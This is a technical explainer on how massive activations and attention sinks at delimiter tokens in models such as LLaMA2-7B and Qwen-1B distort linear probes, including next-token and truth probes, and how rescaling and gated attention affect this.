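The matrix in brackets contains only the model's weights. In the first layer, $x_i$ depends only on the token at position *i*, so a full stop that attended only to itself would get the same output in every text, and the same would hold in the next layer. The full stop, like the first token, would then be in a nearly fixed state when it reached the feed-forward block that creates massive activations. If this state lines up with the trigger direction *s*, the block produces the extreme values.

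Sun and colleagues (2026) trace the self-attention to the normalisation step. In full, RMSNorm also multiplies each dimension by a learned scale *g*:

$$x = g \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The embeddings of delimiters point in nearly the same direction as *g*, so normalisation multiplies their large entries by large scales. This makes their normalised states longer than those of other tokens. The extra length affects a delimiter's attention score with itself more than its other scores, because both the query and the key in that score come from the long state.

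Suppose the first full stop has an attention score of 1 with itself and with each of the three words before it. Then 25% of its attention is on itself. If its normalised state were twice as long, its score would be 4 with itself and 2 with each word, so 71% of its attention would be on itself.

A delimiter becomes a sink only if the fixed transformation also turns it towards *s*, so self-attention alone is not enough. This may be why models differ. *House of Cards* reports that in LLaMA3-8B and Phi-3-mini, full stops also attract much attention in the earliest layers, but only the starting token becomes a sink.

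Sun and colleagues (2024) suggest that training might favour delimiters because a full stop means little by itself, so a model loses less by storing constants there than at a content word. Before the extreme values appear, the early layers may also pass on what little meaning the token has.

Because the first full stop resembles a first token, a probe there may find little information about the text, though more than at a BOS token. Some heads also attend to earlier tokens, so some information about "Summer is warm" can reach the full stop before the jump, and later layers can add more. After the jump, however, its normalised state hardly varies between texts. Its queries therefore hardly vary either, and what it attends to depends very little on its own content. How much information survives is an empirical question that truth probes at the final full stop help to answer.

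### Why later full stops usually stay ordinary

A full stop's attention to itself explains how it can acquire massive activations, but not why the second full stop in LLaMA2-7B doesn't. Both full stops have the same embedding, and rotary encoding depends only on the distance between tokens, so each has the same attention score with itself in the first layer.

The most likely reason is that the second full stop is less isolated, though this is an inference. If each word is one token, the first full stop has three earlier tokens to attend to, and the second has seven, including the first full stop. The first full stop also has a long key, which competes with the second one's own key.

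In the first layer this competition matters little, because both full stops have the same value vector, so a head gets the same result from either. By the second layer their states differ, since each has taken in information from the words before it, and the output can move away from the fixed transformation. It does not have to move very far to prevent a massive activation. The weaker of the two affected tokens in LLaMA2-7B has a largest activation of 802. If the output grows with the square of the alignment with *s*, a token aligned a third as well would reach only about 90, which is below the threshold for a massive activation.

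In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 writes the massive activations, so no token has any when the attention blocks of layers 1 and 2 run. This rules out the simpler explanation that the second full stop has no massive activations because it attends to those of the first.

Two other findings fit the idea of isolation. Siquan Li and others turned a token in the middle of a text into a sink by stopping it from attending to earlier tokens. The rule in LLaMA2-7B covers full stops and newlines together, so a newline can prevent a later full stop from having massive activations even though they are different tokens. A BOS token has this effect in Mistral but not in LLaMA2-7B, so models must differ in which earlier tokens have it.

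In Mixtral, several delimiters in one text can have massive activations, not just the first. These delimiters are mostly early in a 4,096-token input, but sinks can also appear late in long texts.

### What this means for probe data

In LLaMA2-7B, the final full stop of a text may or may not have massive activations. It has them in "Summer is warm.", where it is also the first full stop, but not in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where it is the second. If a dataset contains both kinds of text, reading at the final full stop mixes extreme and ordinary states, even though every text ends in the same character.

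Even a slight imbalance can then ruin a simple probe. Suppose that 52 of 100 true texts and 48 of 100 false texts are a single sentence long, and that the largest activation at the final full stop is 800 in one-sentence texts and close to zero in longer ones. That activation averages about 416 for true texts and 384 for false ones, a difference of 32, while the median activation at that layer is only 0.2. A probe that uses the difference between the class averages as its weights will therefore respond almost entirely to the number of sentences. Its accuracy will be about 52%, even if the other dimensions contain enough information to identify every true text.

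A larger imbalance produces the opposite error. If 80 of the true texts and 20 of the false ones are one sentence long, the same probe reaches 80% accuracy without detecting truth. This resembles a lexical leak. A baseline that uses only the number of sentences would expose it, but a table of the words at the reading position would not, because every entry would be a full stop.

In LLaMA2-7B, a newline has massive activations only if it is the first delimiter, with no full stop or newline before it. In a prompt with a single newline and no earlier full stop, the last newline is also the first delimiter. In a list of ten lines without full stops, the first newline has massive activations and can hold information about one line, while the last has ordinary activations and can hold information about all ten. If a researcher reads the last newline in both kinds of prompt, the hidden states will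 differ in scale as well as in how much text they can summarise.

Several common features of datasets can move the affected token:

- **Headings and questions.** In "Are you cold?" followed by a line break and "Grab a jacket.", the line break comes first and the full stop is ordinary.
- **Abbreviations and decimals.** If the tokenizer treats the point in "Dr." or "3.5" as a full stop, that point may take the massive activations and leave the end of the sentence without them.
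- **Shared instructions.** If a system prompt contains a full stop, every full stop in the user's text is a later one. A probe trained on bare statements will then meet a different kind of state when a researcher applies it to chat prompts.
- **Packed texts.** Some pipelines join several texts into one input to save computation. If tokens can attend across the joins, only the first full stop of the whole input is affected in LLaMA2-7B.

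Instruction tuning can also change which tokens have massive activations. LLaMA2-7B-Chat has them in the same places as the base model, but Sun and colleagues (2024) found that newlines in Mixtral lose them after tuning. A comparison of base and tuned Mixtral at a newline may therefore show a change in scale unrelated to the property being probed.

The simplest remedy is to give both classes the same mix of one-sentence and longer texts and to report accuracy separately for each length. If the final full stop has to be the same kind of token in every text, a researcher using LLaMA2-7B can put the same short sentence before each one. The full stop of that sentence should then have the massive activations, and later full stops should be ordinary, though the added sentence also becomes part of the context.

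## Scaling and normalisation: next-token probes on Qwen-1B

A probe can fail on hidden states that contain the information it needs, because a few very large values disrupt its training. Rescaling the states often fixes this, but the common methods have different effects on sink tokens.

### An illustrative example in 4,096 dimensions

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. An ordinary token has 4,096 entries, each either 0.5 or −0.5, so its norm is 0.5 × √4,096 = 32. A sink token has entries of the same size plus two massive activations of 2,000 and 1,000, which gives it a norm of about 2,236. The massive activations are the same at every sink, so only the small entries, the token's content, carry information about the text.

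Per-token normalisation divides each hidden state by its own norm, which is 32 for the ordinary token and 2,236 for the sink. The same content therefore ends up 70 times smaller at the sink. If some content adds 3 to a probe's score at an ordinary token, it adds only 0.04 at a sink, where the probe's answer depends almost entirely on the bias *b* and the weights on the two massive dimensions.

The sink's content is still there after normalisation, and a probe trained only on sinks could compensate for its smaller scale with weights 70 times as large. But many researchers add an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of the weights, so the penalty on those weights would be 4,900 times as large.

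The example also shows how little cosine similarity reveals about such tokens. For two sinks with unrelated content, it is about

$$\frac{2{,}000^2 + 1{,}000^2}{2{,}000^2 + 1{,}000^2 + 32^2} \approx 0.9998$$

If their content were exactly opposite, the similarity would still be 0.9996.

Some pipelines instead divide all tokens by one constant, such as the root-mean-square norm over the dataset. If 1% of the tokens are sinks, this is

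$$\sqrt{0.99 \times 32^2 + 0.01 \times 2{,}236^2} \approx 226$$

Without sinks it would be 32, so a few sinks make every ordinary token about seven times smaller. Scaling by a single constant leaves the ratio between large and small entries unchanged, so it does not solve the problem. It also makes an L2 penalty on the ordinary content about 50 times as large, because the probe's weights must be seven times as large to produce the same score.

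Per-dimension standardisation subtracts each dimension's mean $\mu_k$ and divides by its standard deviation $s_k$:

$$h'_k = \frac{h_k - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

In the dimension where sinks have a value of 2,000, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is about 199. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the variation of ordinary tokens from ±0.5 to ±0.0025 in that dimension, and to ±0.005 in the other massive dimension. The remaining 4,094 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.5, so their entries become ±1 at both ordinary tokens and sinks.

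The table compares the methods. For per-token normalisation and the single constant, the scale is set so that the root mean square of the entries is 1.

| Method | Content of ordinary token | Content of sink | Largest entry of sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | 2,000 |
| Per-token normalisation | ±1 | ±0.014 | 57 |
| One constant for all tokens | ±0.14 | ±0.14 | 567 |
| Per-dimension standardisation | ±1, except in two dimensions | ±1 | 10 |

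The 10 in the last row does not depend on the size of the massive activation. If a dimension has the same large value at a proportion *p* of tokens and is close to zero elsewhere, standardisation turns the large value into √((1 − *p*)/*p*). When *p* is 1%, this is 9.95, whether the original value was 2,000 or 20,000.

### When rescaling changes what a probe can learn

Per-dimension standardisation does not change which classes a linear probe can separate. As *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out, it is an affine transformation, and the probe has a bias term that can absorb the shift. A probe with weights $w'$ and bias $b'$ on standardised states gives the same scores as a probe on raw states with

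$$w_k = \frac{w'_k}{s_k}, \qquad b = b' - \sum_k \frac{w'_k\,\mu_k}{s_k}$$

If the two probes perform differently, the cause must be the training procedure or the penalty. Researchers need the same conversion to compare the directions of two probes or to add a probe's direction to a model's hidden states, because $w'$ and $w$ can point in quite different directions.

Per-token normalisation is not affine, because each token has a different divisor, and it removes any information in the norm. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tests how much this loss matters for linear probes of truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. It compares probes trained on the raw hidden states, on the states divided by their norms, and on the norms alone, in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The first two kinds of probe performed almost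 equally well, while probes on the norms alone stayed near chance.

This suggests that per-token normalisation does little harm when all the hidden states come from ordinary tokens, but it does not show that the method is safe for a mixture of ordinary tokens and sinks. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the first token in Llama and Qwen models has a distinct distribution of norms. In a mixture, a probe can use the norm to identify sinks, which helps it separate the classes if one has more sinks than the other.

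Standardisation is also risky when the proportion of sinks changes between training and test data. If the means and standard deviations come from ordinary tokens only, the massive dimensions in the example have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a sink in the test data gets a standardised value of 4,000 in those dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, this could happen to a probe that was fitted at the final full stop of texts with several sentences and then applied to single sentences.

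At a BOS token, every dimension is constant apart from rounding differences between batches. Dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge those differences to the size of real features. If all the true statements were in one batch and all the false ones in another, a probe might appear to detect truth. Leaving dimensions with near-zero standard deviation unscaled avoids this.

### Why gradient descent goes wrong

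Gradient descent trains a probe by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. For the logistic probe described earlier, with a label *y* of 1 or 0, the gradient for weight *k* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p - y)\,h_k$$

The gradient is proportional to the activation, so a massive dimension dominates it. Suppose an untrained probe assigns a probability of 0.5 to a true statement whose reading position is a sink from the example. The gradient has a magnitude of 0.25 in an ordinary dimension and 1,000 in the largest. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes an ordinary weight by 0.00025 and the weight on the largest dimension by 1.

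That weight now adds 2,000 to the score of every sink, so the probe assigns a probability of almost 1 to "true" for every statement read at a sink. If the next statement is false, the gradient in that dimension is 2,000, the weight falls from 1 to −1, and the probability drops to almost 0 for every statement. The weights on the content have barely changed.

A lower learning rate stops these swings but makes the probe learn very slowly. The largest step that doesn't overshoot depends on the curvature of the loss. For an untrained logistic probe, the curvature in a given direction is a quarter of the mean squared size of the data in that direction. If sinks make up 1% of the data, the curvature is 0.25 × 0.01 × 5,000,000 = 12,500 along the sink direction, but only 0.0625 in an ordinary dimension.

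Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, so the limit here is 0.00016. At that rate, each step removes about 0.001% of the remaining error in an ordinary dimension, and removing 63% of it takes about 100,000 steps. Standardisation brings the curvatures to a similar size, so the learning rate in this example can be roughly 25,000 times as high. The gain is smaller in real models, whose dimensions are correlated.

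Adaptive optimisers such as Adam only partly solve the problem. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, so all weights initially change by about the learning rate. This lets the probe learn from ordinary dimensions, but changing the weight on the largest dimension by 0.001 still changes the score of a sink by 2. With an activation of 17,536, the same step would change the score by more than 17.

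### Why an L2 penalty goes wrong

An L2 penalty also causes problems, even if the optimiser finds the best weights. It adds a term proportional to $\sum_k w_k^2$ to the loss, which discourages the probe from relying heavily on accidental patterns. But a dimension that varies less needs a larger weight to have the same effect, so the penalty on it is larger.

In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the largest activation has a standard deviation of 141, while an activation of median size has one of about 0.3. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, the probe needs a weight of 0.007 on the first and 3.3 on the second. The penalty is therefore about 220,000 times smaller for the massive dimension. The probe will tend to use accidental variation in that dimension, while the penalty shrinks the weights on small dimensions that may contain the information.

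*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) standardises the 2,560 hidden-state dimensions before fitting logistic regression with an L2 penalty. It computes the means and standard deviations from the training data only, so the test texts don't influence the probe. It also saves them with each probe and reuses them on other datasets. Standardising each new dataset separately could give the same hidden state different scores depending on the other texts in the dataset.

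### The Qwen-1B experiment

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, directly tested how much these problems affect a real probe. They compared two public versions of Qwen-1B, one with standard attention and one with a learned gate that scales each attention head's output. The gated version has much smaller massive activations. Across the texts and layers they examined, the largest value was 17,536 in the ungated model, at the first token in layer 8, and 378 in the gated one.

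Most of the difference in norm between the ungated and gated models comes from a single dimension. The largest norm in the ungated model averaged 11,854.5 over layers and texts, and the largest single activation averaged 11,839.5, so one entry makes up more than 99% of the squared norm. In the gated model, the averages were 146.3 and 87.2.

For every layer, Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the next token from the current token's hidden state. The texts came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and were up to 128 tokens long. Such a probe has a weight vector $w_v$ and a bias $b_v$ for every token *v* in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with softmax:

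$$q_v = \frac{e^{w_v \cdot h + b_v}}{\sum_u e^{w_u \cdot h + b_u}}, \qquad L = -\ln q_y$$

Here *y* is the token that actually comes next, and a lower loss *L* is better. A uniform guess over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has a loss of ln 150,000 ≈ 11.9.

The experiment varied the scaling, the length of training and whether the first position was included.

| Hidden states | Training | First position | Ungated model compared with gated |
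|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 epoch, learning rate 0.001 | included | much worse in layers 8–28 |
| Standardised per dimension | 1 epoch, learning rate 0.001 | included | slightly worse in layers 8–17 |
| Standardised per dimension | 1 epoch, learning rate 0.001 | left out | about equal |
| Standardised per dimension | up to 5 epochs, learning rate 0.0001 | included or left out | about equal |

On raw states, the ungated model's probes did worse than a uniform guess in layers 8–28. Missing information cannot explain this, because a probe could do better by ignoring the hidden states. A probe with all its weights and biases at zero makes a uniform guess, and one that learns only the biases can improve on that because some tokens are more common than others.

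The massive activations can produce such losses. If the weights for a wrong token and the right one differ by 0.003 in a dimension with a value of 17,536, the wrong token's score can be 53 higher. The loss for that prediction is then at least 53, more than four times the loss of the uniform guess.

Standardisation removed most of the gap without changing the model, the texts or the length of training. Since it leaves the set of possible linear probes unchanged, the information must have been available in the raw states, and training must have failed to find it. This comparison involves only the ungated model, so it does not depend on how well the two models match.

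The small remaining gap in layers 8–17 disappeared when Kim and colleagues left out the first position. In texts of 128 tokens, the first token is 1 in 128 training examples. If only that token has a massive activation, standardisation leaves it about 11 standard deviations from the mean, which is still an unusual input. The probe might predict badly at the first token, or the first token might distort the weights the probe uses everywhere else.

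Training for longer with a lower learning rate also largely closed this remaining gap, but those probes used standardised states, so the experiment does not show that longer training alone would be enough for a probe on raw states. The illustrative calculation suggests that it could take a very long time.

### What the experiment says about ordinary tokens and sinks

The standardised results show that ordinary tokens in both models contain about the same amount of linearly readable information about the next token. From the raw results alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that the ungated model loses this information in its middle layers, or that gating gives a model better representations, but the standardised results support neither claim.

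We can learn very little about the sink itself from these results. The first token contributes less than 1% of the average, so if its loss were 3 higher, the average would rise by about 0.02. Scaling cannot help at the first token, because its state holds no information about the rest of the text. The state at a first full stop could hold more, but measuring this would require evaluating a probe at that position alone.

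The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one pair of models in the appendix of a preprint, and the probes predict the next token rather than a property such as truth. A next-token probe has thousands of outputs and reads every position, so the optimisation problem is probably worse for it than for a two-class probe at one fixed token. Logistic regression with a solver that runs to convergence may also avoid the slow learning, though not the distorted penalty.

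### When leaving out the first position is not enough

Leaving out the first position works only if the other tokens have no massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along the first principal component. Leaving out the first position reduced that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

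Even rare sinks can dominate the variance. In the illustrative example, sinks make up 1% of the tokens, but the direction of their massive activations accounts for 98% of the total variance.

Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers often judge them by the share of variance they explain. If $w_1$ is the share along the first principal component and the autoencoder reconstructs that component almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is larger than the reported figure by a factor of about

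$$\frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. A probe on the reconstructed states could therefore perform poorly even though the reconstruction looks almost perfect.

The large component also affected which features appeared important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features in one training run had no close match in another. Delisle and Tan reduced the problem by subtracting the component before training and adding it back afterwards:

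$$h_\perp = h - (v_1 \cdot h)\,v_1$$

Here $v_1$ is a unit vector along the first principal component, which Delisle and Tan compute from centred data. In the affected models, the proportion of the top 50 features that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

The same subtraction could be used to preprocess a probe's inputs. Unlike per-dimension standardisation, it removes a direction completely, including any information ordinary tokens have there. But it removes only one direction out of thousands, and it leaves the content of sinks and ordinary tokens on the same scale.

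### How gated attention reduces sinks

The problem is smaller in models that do not produce massive activations in the first place. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of gated attention in models with 1.7 and 15 billion parameters. The most effective one multiplies each head's output *Y* by a learned gate before the model combines the heads:

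$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

*X* is the normalised hidden state of the attending token, and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. The sigmoid σ keeps every gate value between 0 and 1, so when the context contains nothing relevant to a head, the gate can scale the head's output to nearly zero without relying on a sink.

The gate reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In layer 21, where the sink was especially strong, it fell from 83% to 4%. After training on 400 billion tokens, the 15-billion-parameter model had a lower perplexity with the gate (5.761) than without it (6.026).

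Attention sinks and massive activations do not always decrease together. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) notes that in the same study the mean largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate that used the same values for all heads also reduced the activations, but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token. In such a model, the first token would look ordinary to a probe but still attract much of the attention.

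Kim and colleagues found a similar effect of gating during training. They trained two versions of Pythia-410M on 15 billion tokens and measured the largest activation in each layer at 56 checkpoints. Its average rose from 8.7 to 320 in the ungated model but never exceeded 69.4 in the gated one.

But a gate on the attention output does not guarantee small activations, so the scale of the hidden states still needs to be checked in models with gated attention. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two-billion-parameter models in which the gate reduced the largest activation only from about 6,000 to about 2,800. They attribute most of the large activations that remain in gated models to outlier dimensions.

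### Other designs that reduce sinks

Some models have a learned sink that does not belong to any token. The model adds a learned number *c* to each head's softmax, so that the weights on the real tokens can sum to less than one:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{e^{c} + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

If *c* is much larger than the scores of the real tokens, the head outputs almost nothing. The model can use this instead of storing a sink in the hidden state of its first token.

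Another approach replaces softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one. When Kim and colleagues inserted one such function, Softpick, into Qwen-1B without further training, the measures of attention sinks changed by less than 2% because the first token still had the highest scores. In a 340-million-parameter model trained with Softpick from the start, the average attention on the main sink tokens was about 24 times lower than in a matching softmax model. Researchers therefore cannot expect to remove the sinks from an existing model by changing its attention function just before probing.

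Linear attention, which has no softmax, also limits large activations. In the two-billion-parameter models of Qiu and colleagues (2026), the largest activation was about 510 with linear attention and 1,800 in a hybrid that used softmax in a quarter of its attention layers. Outlier dimensions remained even in the linear model.

### What remains in released models

Qiu and colleagues (2026) also examined four released models, two of which have designs that reduce sinks.

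| Model | Attention | Massive activations | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | standard softmax | above 1,000 at the first token | first-token sink; dimension 1423 large at most tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no output gate or learned sink | present | attention sinks and outlier dimensions |
| Qwen3-Next | gated | none prominent; maximum 38.5 | weaker sinks; dimension 1572 large at all tokens |
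| GPT-OSS | learned sink | none | outlier dimensions |

In Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423 is an outlier dimension at most tokens and also carries a massive activation at the first token. In the LLaMA2 models, the outlier dimensions and the massive dimensions did not overlap. Because this differs between models, removing the massive dimensions may also remove some outlier dimensions, and vice versa.

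Other released models use gates. Raschka's *gated attention* describes a gate in Trinity Large, which combines layers that attend to nearby tokens with layers that attend to the whole text. Kimi K3 has gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the other 69. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the Kimi K3 report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. Their own experiments cannot supply the missing measurements, because they used models with about a million parameters, in which gating did not reproduce its known effect.

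Gated models can still have sinks on tokens other than the first. In the gated versions of Qwen-1B and Pythia-410M, Kim and colleagues excluded the first position and selected up to eight tokens that received at least half as much attention as the strongest remaining one. They found about 6.7 such tokens per text and layer on average, and 43–45% of these were delimiters such as full stops, commas and newlines. An inserted end-of-text token also remained a sink in gated models.

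However, this criterion always selects at least one token, even if attention is spread fairly evenly. The count shows where the remaining attention is concentrated, but it doesn't show that the delimiters have massive activations. The values in the gated Qwen-1B are so small that a probe at one of these delimiters would probably have no serious scaling problem.

### Large values as a way of rescaling the other dimensions

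Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that models develop large values because they are useful together with normalisation. Under RMSNorm, a large value in one dimension makes all the others smaller. If the content has norm *n* and the large values have a combined norm of *a*, the content's norm after RMSNorm is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2 + a^2}}$$

In the illustrative example, this is 64 at an ordinary token and about 0.9 at a sink. By changing *a*, a model can control how strongly the rest of the hidden state affects the next block.

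Several experiments support this account:

- **Removing normalisation.** Replacing RMSNorm with a function that treats each dimension separately reduced the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73, but the model's loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. Training also became unstable at the usual learning rate.
- **Clipping.** Limiting activations to 100 or less made training fail in a model with standard attention. A limit of 1,000 allowed it to finish with a slightly higher loss.
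- **Providing another way to rescale.** In a model that already had gated attention, adding a second gate after every RMSNorm reduced the largest activation from about 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss.

The learned scales in RMSNorm are further evidence. In one model, dimension 304 was large at nearly every token, but its learned scale was as low as 0.004, while most others were close to 1. The large value therefore shrank the other dimensions during normalisation, and the learned scale then reduced the large value itself to almost nothing.

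The experiments support the account best for outlier dimensions, because massive activations at sink tokens also help attract attention. Qiu and colleagues do not explain why models need this kind of rescaling.

If the account is right, removing or standardising the large dimensions loses little information. This fits the earlier finding that LLaMA2-7B works just as well after replacing its massive activations with their averages. It would also mean that the difference in scale matters to the model. In the example, content at the sink reaches the next block at one-seventieth of the strength of content at an ordinary token, whereas a probe on standardised states receives both at full strength.

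Such a probe could succeed at a sink by finding information that has almost no effect on later layers. Its accuracy shows only that the information is present in the hidden state. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher would have to change the sink's content while leaving its massive activations in place, and measure whether the output changes.

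## Truth probes read at the final full stop

The best-known probes that read a delimiter are truth probes. They use the hidden state at the closing full stop of a short statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", to predict whether the statement is true. In many models that full stop is an ordinary token, but in LLaMA2-7B it carries massive activations when the input is a single sentence, because it is then the first full stop in the text.

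### Where the practice comes from

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements. Other researchers still use their datasets, which include statements about the locations of cities, negations of these, and pairs of them joined together.

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide which hidden states to probe. To do this, a researcher runs the model on a true and a false statement, copies the hidden state of one token at one layer from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the model's answer moves from "false" towards "true", the copied state held information that the answer depends on. Repeating this for every token and layer shows which states affect the answer. They found a small group of such states and took their probes' inputs from it.

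Patching is better evidence for a reading position than the causal mask. The mask shows only that the last token *could* hold information about the whole statement, whereas patching tests whether the model uses the information at that token. Patching should also be less sensitive to massive activations than a probe is. If the closing full stop has massive activations in both runs, copying its state replaces them with nearly identical values, so any effect must come mainly from the other dimensions. A token can therefore matter in a patching experiment even if a badly scaled probe fails on it.

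Marks and Tegmark also introduced mass-mean probing, which takes the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes as the probe's weights:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

They report that it identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. It needs no gradient descent, so it avoids the slow training that massive activations cause. In this simple form, though, it ignores how much each dimension varies.

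### How a full stop can hold information about a sentence

A full stop has the same embedding in every statement. Any difference between its activations in true and false statements must therefore come from attention to earlier tokens.

In the sentence about Paris, this could happen in two ways. The model might compare the city with the country at "France", where the hidden state can include information from "Paris", and then copy the result to the full stop. Or it might copy the city and the country to the full stop separately and compare them in the feed-forward blocks there.

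Language models similarly collect information about sentiment first at commas, full stops and some neutral nouns, rather than moving it straight from emotional words to the last token.

A model that only predicts the next token may keep track of truth because knowing whether the last statement was true helps it predict the next one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

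A simple calculation shows roughly how much a model gains by telling true documents from false ones. Suppose that half of all documents contain only true statements about cities, and the other half name one of 100 wrong countries at random. After "Berlin is in", a model that cannot tell the two kinds apart gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and each wrong country 0.005. A model that can tell them apart gives "Germany" a probability of 1 in a true document and each wrong country 0.01 in a false one. Both probabilities double, so the loss on each country name falls by ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

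Ravfogel and colleagues reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer. The transformer memorised individual facts within a few training steps and learned to separate true from false linearly only much later. They found a corresponding pattern in pretrained models. This explains why a stored truth value would help the model predict later tokens, but not why the model would store it at a full stop. The full stop is convenient because it is the first token after the complete statement, but the last word would serve as well.

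### What the full stop holds at different layers

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained a separate logistic probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They read the final token because the causal mask lets it draw on the whole input. All their statements end in a full stop.

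In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on simple city statements is almost perfect from layer 4 on. But at layers 4 to 10 it gets negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. This would make sense if the full stop at these layers encodes whether the city and the country belong together. "The city of Paris is not in Australia." is true, but Paris and Australia don't belong together, so the probe gives the statement a low score. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also works on negated statements.

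Poulis and colleagues measured the change by splitting the variance related to truth between two directions, only one of which reverses its meaning when a statement contains "not".

| Layer | Share of the direction that reverses | Share of the direction that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16, the direction that does not reverse accounts for the larger share. A high score at a full stop in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the token encodes whether the sentence is true.

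Some statements remain difficult at every layer. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." gives an AUROC of about 1, but a model can solve it by checking each city separately. With five cities, the AUROC falls to about 0.8. Most of the drop occurs between two cities and three, which suggests that the difficulty comes from counting rather than sentence length.

A probe trained on the two-city statements reaches only 0.57 on the five-city ones, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reaches 0.82. So the full stop holds some information about the longer lists, but in a different direction. The model may never compute the complete answer, or it may represent the answer at another token or in a non-linear form. Poulis and colleagues could not tell these possibilities apart because they probed only the final token.

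### When the closing full stop has massive activations

A truth probe read at the final full stop of a one-sentence statement should encounter massive activations in LLaMA2-7B but not in LLaMA2-13B. This is an inference from where Sun and colleagues (2024) found massive activations in the two models. No published study appears to have compared truth probes at full stops with and without massive activations while holding everything else fixed.

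The difference matters for Marks and Tegmark's conclusion that language models represent truth linearly "at scale", because higher accuracy in LLaMA2-13B might only mean that its full stop is easier for a probe to read. LLaMA2-70B can serve as a partial check, because its massive activations also occur at delimiters. If a probe worked well at an affected full stop in that model, it would show that massive activations alone do not make probes fail.

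Mass-mean probes are vulnerable even if every text contains exactly one sentence and both classes have the same average activations in the massive dimensions. Suppose, for illustration, that:

- there are 797 true and 797 false statements, as in the set of city statements that Poulis and colleagues used;
- the largest activation at the full stop averages 800 and has a standard deviation of 44, or 5.5%;
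- each of the other 4,095 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is 0.1 higher for true statements, independently of the rest.

Chance alone will make the two class averages differ in the massive dimension, typically by

$$44 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{797}} \approx 2.2$$

The probe uses this accidental difference as a weight, so the massive dimension spreads its scores by 2.2 × 44 ≈ 97. The ordinary dimensions separate the classes' average scores by only 4,095 × 0.1² ≈ 41. The probe would therefore be right about 58% of the time, although the ordinary dimensions alone would separate the classes almost perfectly. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before computing the averages fixes this.

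Poulis and colleagues subtract the mean before training their probes, but do not report dividing by the standard deviation. Subtraction alone is not enough. In the example, it would remove the constant 800 but leave a standard deviation of 44, nearly 150 times that of an ordinary dimension.

Their models probably don't have this problem. Close relatives of all four have ordinary full stops, and the variance at the final token also suggests this. In the example, the massive dimension would account for about 84% of the variance, but for the city statements at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth direction accounts for 17% and the largest direction orthogonal to it for 29%. Their good results therefore show that an ordinary full stop can encode whether a sentence is true, but not whether the full stop in LLaMA2-7B can.

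### Can an affected full stop still collect information?

An affected full stop can still collect information even though its queries are nearly constant. A fixed query can attend to "France", and the value it retrieves can differ between true and false statements. The attention block then adds that value to the hidden state without shrinking it.

Two things probably limit how much information the full stop gains from other tokens. First, many heads may give most of their attention to the sinks. If a head gives them 90%, all the other tokens share the remaining 10%. Second, the feed-forward blocks at the full stop receive its small dimensions at a greatly reduced scale, so they can hardly process what the attention blocks have copied there.

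The model should therefore be better able to store a finished result at an affected full stop than to compute one there. If it computes whether the statement is true at "France", it can copy the answer to the full stop, where a well-scaled probe may find it. The probe is more likely to fail if the model has to make the comparison at the full stop itself.

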